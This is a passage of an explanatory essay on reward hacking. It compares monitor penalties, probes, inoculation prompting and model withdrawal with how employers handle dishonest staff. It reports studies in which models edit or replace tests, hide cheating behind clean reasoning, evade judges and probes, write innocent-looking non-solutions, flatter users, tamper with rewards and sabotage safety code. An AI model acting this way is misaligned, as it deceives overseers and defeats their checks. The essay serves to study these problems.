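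Deterrence and selection can overlap. A model that has learned to aim for a high score may stop using a cheat as soon as it learns that its grader penalises that cheat. This is close to deterrence, but it lasts only as long as the model expects to be graded.

### How a penalty can favour hidden cheating

Suppose honest attempts at some hard tasks pass 30% of the time, while cheats fail if a monitor catches them and pass otherwise. The model can cheat blatantly, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, or subtly, which it catches 10% of the time. Each new model is trained to copy the attempts that passed.

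| Model | Honest attempts | Blatant cheats | Subtle cheats | Attempts that the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 8% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Second | 91.2% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Third | 82.7% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 2.4% |
| Fourth | 62.4% | 0.2% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The fourth model cheats almost four times as often as the first, but the monitor flags only about half as many of its attempts. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because subtle cheats pass more often than honest work and so spread, while blatant ones pass less often and disappear.

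In this example, honesty wins against a way of cheating only if the monitor catches more than 70% of it. A harsher penalty lowers that figure. Suppose a pass earns one point and a flag costs P points. Let h be the share of honest attempts that pass, d the share of cheats the monitor catches, and f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. Honesty then earns more on average if:

d − f > (1 − h) / P

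With no false alarms, a penalty of two points reduces the required catch rate from 70% to 35%. The penalty would have to exceed seven points to make the subtle cheats unprofitable. If the monitor also flagged 10% of honest attempts, no penalty would be large enough, because the monitor would flag honest attempts as often as subtle cheats.

### Cheating behind clean reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests. The model learned to cheat openly, for example by rewriting the grading script, and it often stated its plan in its chain of thought. The researchers then penalised suspicious reasoning. According to the summary in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model kept cheating at a high rate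 but hid its intentions.

This penalty was worse than no penalty because it removed the evidence without stopping the cheating. OpenAI's later confession training avoids this problem by scoring answers and confessions separately.

Research by Drori and colleagues suggests that penalties can make a model's chain of thought less revealing even when they are based only on the model's final output.

### Training against a monitor

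In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested which penalties work. They did 670 training runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, repeating each set-up ten times with the training data in a different order. The model did not write out its reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers and internal activity.

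In the main experiments, the model solved programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would check the solution. If the model defined its own run_tests, that function replaced the real check and could pass any solution. Wong and colleagues counted a run as cheating if successful cheats came to outnumber correct solutions. By this measure, every run without a monitor ended in cheating.

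They then tried two kinds of monitor: a larger model that judged each answer, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). The model gained three points for a correct solution and lost three for a flag, but most runs still ended in cheating.

Before the training runs, the judge gave correct verdicts on 86% of a set of test answers. In the first three runs that used it, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in the training, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. So the model had found weaknesses that different judges shared, and replacing the judge would not have solved the problem.

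Some of the tricks were very simple, such as adding an explanation after the code, which appeared in 5% of cheats in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with the judge. Neatly labelled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes, so together they probably explain only part of the decline.

When trained against the probe, the model first relied on cheats that the probe already tended to miss. Later its internal activity shifted, so that the probe gave similar answers lower scores. Training changed the activity that the probe measured, whereas an employee trying to beat a lie detector would have to control his own pulse.

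For comparison, Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors that started from the true answer and made mistakes at random, which left the model no pattern to exploit. One that was right only 70% of the time worked at least as well as the real monitors, even though the judge had been more accurate than that before training. About 35% of honest attempts succeeded when cheating began to spread. At that rate, by the formula above, honesty brings more reward than cheating if such a monitor is right more than 82.5% of the time.

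Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, and very heavy ones could outweigh the reward for solving the problem. In one set-up, the penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion, up to twice the value of a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model gave up on the problems and wrote answers that merely looked innocent. One such answer in the study was a program that printed "Hello, world!". A clerk who fears the auditors might similarly stop approving any payments.

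Developers can also discard flagged attempts without penalising them. This stopped the shift in internal activity, but the model could still use cheats that the probe missed. Even with a perfect filter that discarded every successful cheat, the model still cheated in four of ten runs. The remaining attempts included failed cheats and attempts that replaced the test even though their solutions were correct, so training could still reinforce the habit.

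Cheating was less common on easier problems, even without a monitor. It occurred in only 60% of unmonitored runs on the easiest set, presumably because honest solutions passed often enough that cheating had less of an advantage.

The study also tested a penalty for sycophancy. The model answered questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. It earned one point for matching a doctor's reference answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Sycophancy grew even though correct answers earned more, and a simple penalty based on a probe did not reduce it.

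Wong and colleagues then used easier questions and a more capable judge, and made the monitors flag more answers. For the probe, they also discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Sycophancy was 22 to 23 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, about the same as in a model never rewarded for agreeing. Medical accuracy hardly changed. So a penalty can reduce flattery, at least when developers know what kind of flattery to look for.

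### When detection is reliable

Other researchers have had more success with penalties for cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests. Strong penalties based on a monitor of the model's internal activity cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. The model kept producing honest, correct solutions, and the monitor stayed accurate.

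The monitor was trained on 133,009 labelled attempts at the same kind of task, including failed cheats, while the main probe in Wong and colleagues' study was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When they used a probe trained on cheats from their own coding task, it also suppressed cheating, although in new runs the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. A developer with thousands of examples of a cheat is therefore in a much better position than one preparing for an unknown cheat.

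Khalifa and colleagues used a task where cheating was very easy to detect. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat only by editing the puzzle or the test, which a comparison of the files would reveal. Penalties that took away between a quarter and three quarters of the reward brought cheating below 20% while honest performance kept improving, and the largest penalties worked best.

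The effect carried over to other programming tasks. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another as the penalty increased. This suggests that a penalty for one cheat can make a model more honest in general.

Removing cheats from the model's training examples worked better than any penalty. Khalifa and colleagues had first trained the model on example answers by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers. When they removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any penalty.

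### How cheating spreads to other misconduct

Dishonesty can also carry over from one task to another. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks the models could game, starting with sycophancy. In a small share of later trials, the models changed the program that sets their own reward, which is called reward tampering. Training them not to game the early tasks made tampering less common but did not end it.

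In that study, researchers deliberately led models from mild faults to serious ones. A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), found that serious faults could appear without that progression. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats were possible.

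The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much wider misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier example in which models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

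MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character. Training that rewards cheating may therefore strengthen everything else such a character would do. This differs from a trick spreading through selection, because nobody rewarded the sabotage.

Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the model's misconduct. After preference training on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations, but up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained on tasks where it acted by itself.

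### Permission to cheat

Anthropic compares the model with Edmund in Shakespeare's *King Lear*. People call Edmund "base" because his parents were not married, and he decides to become the villain they take him for. If the harm comes from the label, a developer might prevent it by changing what cheating means, even if the model still cheats.

This is the idea behind inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds a line to the prompt to tell the model that the shortcut is allowed, or even to ask for it, and then removes the line before anyone uses the model. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time during training. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

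*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that inoculation prompting reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. The instructions that worked best were those that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training. This is probably because, when an instruction already makes a model cheat, training does less to change how the model behaves without that instruction.

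Khalifa and colleagues had more mixed results. Inoculation almost eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but the model's honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. A penalty preserved that performance better.

### What brings the behaviour back

An inoculated model has still learned the bad behaviour, and a prompt that resembles the training instruction may bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those 90 examples.

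Researchers inoculated ten copies of a model by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this instruction, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time. With it, those seven gave his name nearly always. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some copies but led others to give his name up to 90% of the time. Even telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could lead it to give Hitler's name.

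A developer who tested such a model with ordinary prompts would probably conclude that inoculation had worked. The trigger can also sound harmless. Copies trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers when prompted to be truth-seeking.

These experiments used fixed training examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues found weaker effects when they moved closer to Anthropic's conditions. In one test, GPT-4.1 had learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original instruction, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% if it had written them itself. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the examples reduced the rate of misaligned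 answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

They also think inoculation works better for cheating on tests than for playing Hitler, because models associate cheating less strongly with evil. This would help explain Anthropic's better results, but it is still a hypothesis.

Later studies have looked for ways to find or weaken the triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it produces internal activity similar to that of the training instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding a small set of clean examples in varied contexts to the training made the unwanted behaviour much less common.

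### Whether permission would make people more honest

People may also become more dishonest with practice. *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a game described in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*. Eighty adults looked at jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies, then advised a partner with a worse view. In some rounds, the adviser earned more if the partner overestimated the amount.

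Across 60 jars, people's lies grew when the liars themselves benefited. When only the partner benefited, people still lied, but the lies did not grow. Brain scans of 25 participants showed that activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined as people repeated their lies. A larger decline predicted a larger increase in the next lie. Garrett and colleagues suggest that lying gradually stops feeling bad.

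This evidence is not conclusive. An outside neuroscientist told Scientific American that the brain results needed to be replicated in a larger sample. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports an experiment in which lying tended, if anything, to decline over time. Its participants earned money from every correct trial, while Garrett and colleagues paid for one trial chosen at random, which may explain the different results.

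The similarity to MacDiarmid and colleagues' model is also limited. Garrett and colleagues observed one kind of lie getting bigger, not a move from lying about pennies to sabotage. They attribute this to a fading emotion, while the explanation for the model depends on what it learned from text.

None of these experiments tested whether open permission to cheat would make people more honest elsewhere. It might, because *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* reports that people see a lie as less serious if it has a justification. A poker player who bluffs need not think of himself as a liar, so unlike Edmund, he has no bad reputation to live up to. But if feeling bad about one lie discourages people from telling another, permission could remove that restraint.

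An employer would also struggle to limit the effects of permission to cheat. If Wells Fargo had told its staff that fake accounts were acceptable for one quarter, it would have harmed customers, and employees would have drawn conclusions about what the bank really valued. A model that cheats in a training exercise harms no customer, and its developer can delete the permission afterwards, but Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the model keeps some of what it learned from that permission.

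### Dismissal and reputation

Employers more often dismiss dishonest workers than try to reform them. Dismissal removes the offender, warns his colleagues and leaves a mark on his record. Concern for reputation can itself deter dishonesty. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* reports that people told fewer lies for their own gain when their reputation was at risk.

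The closest equivalent to dismissal for a model is withdrawal, which OpenAI used for the flattering update to GPT-4o. Withdrawal is more thorough in one respect, because a company can remove every copy it runs, though it cannot remove copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Withdrawal does not warn other models the way a dismissal warns colleagues, unless information about it enters their training and they have learned to respond to such information.

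A withdrawn model's habits can survive in its successors, as the habit of mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's models. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model on o4-mini's answers, and the few cheats in those answers had a disproportionately large effect on it. A developer who replaces a dishonest model therefore also has to check any training data it wrote for the next one.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats keeping or discarding copies of a model as a form of evolution. Large numbers do not protect the copies, because they all face the same conditions. If every copy does something that people do not reward at that moment, none survives.

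Suppose, as a simplified example, that people keep only the blunt copies of a model in 80% of periods and only the flattering copies in the other 20%, and that the surviving copies then multiply. A model whose copies are always blunt dies out in the first period that favours flattery. The model whose copies multiply fastest in the long run is blunt 80% of the time and flattering 20% of the time. Discarding copies this way therefore reproduces people's changing tastes, including their taste for flattery.

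Retraining a model has no close equivalent in employment, because it changes the model itself and keeps it in use. It also makes the model's record less useful. An accountant's past conduct is informative because people usually change slowly, but a few days of training can make a model more honest, or only better at evading its monitor. The old test results describe the model before retraining, so the developer has to test it again.

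The company remains the same company when it retrains or withdraws a model, so a fine or a damaged reputation can still deter it.
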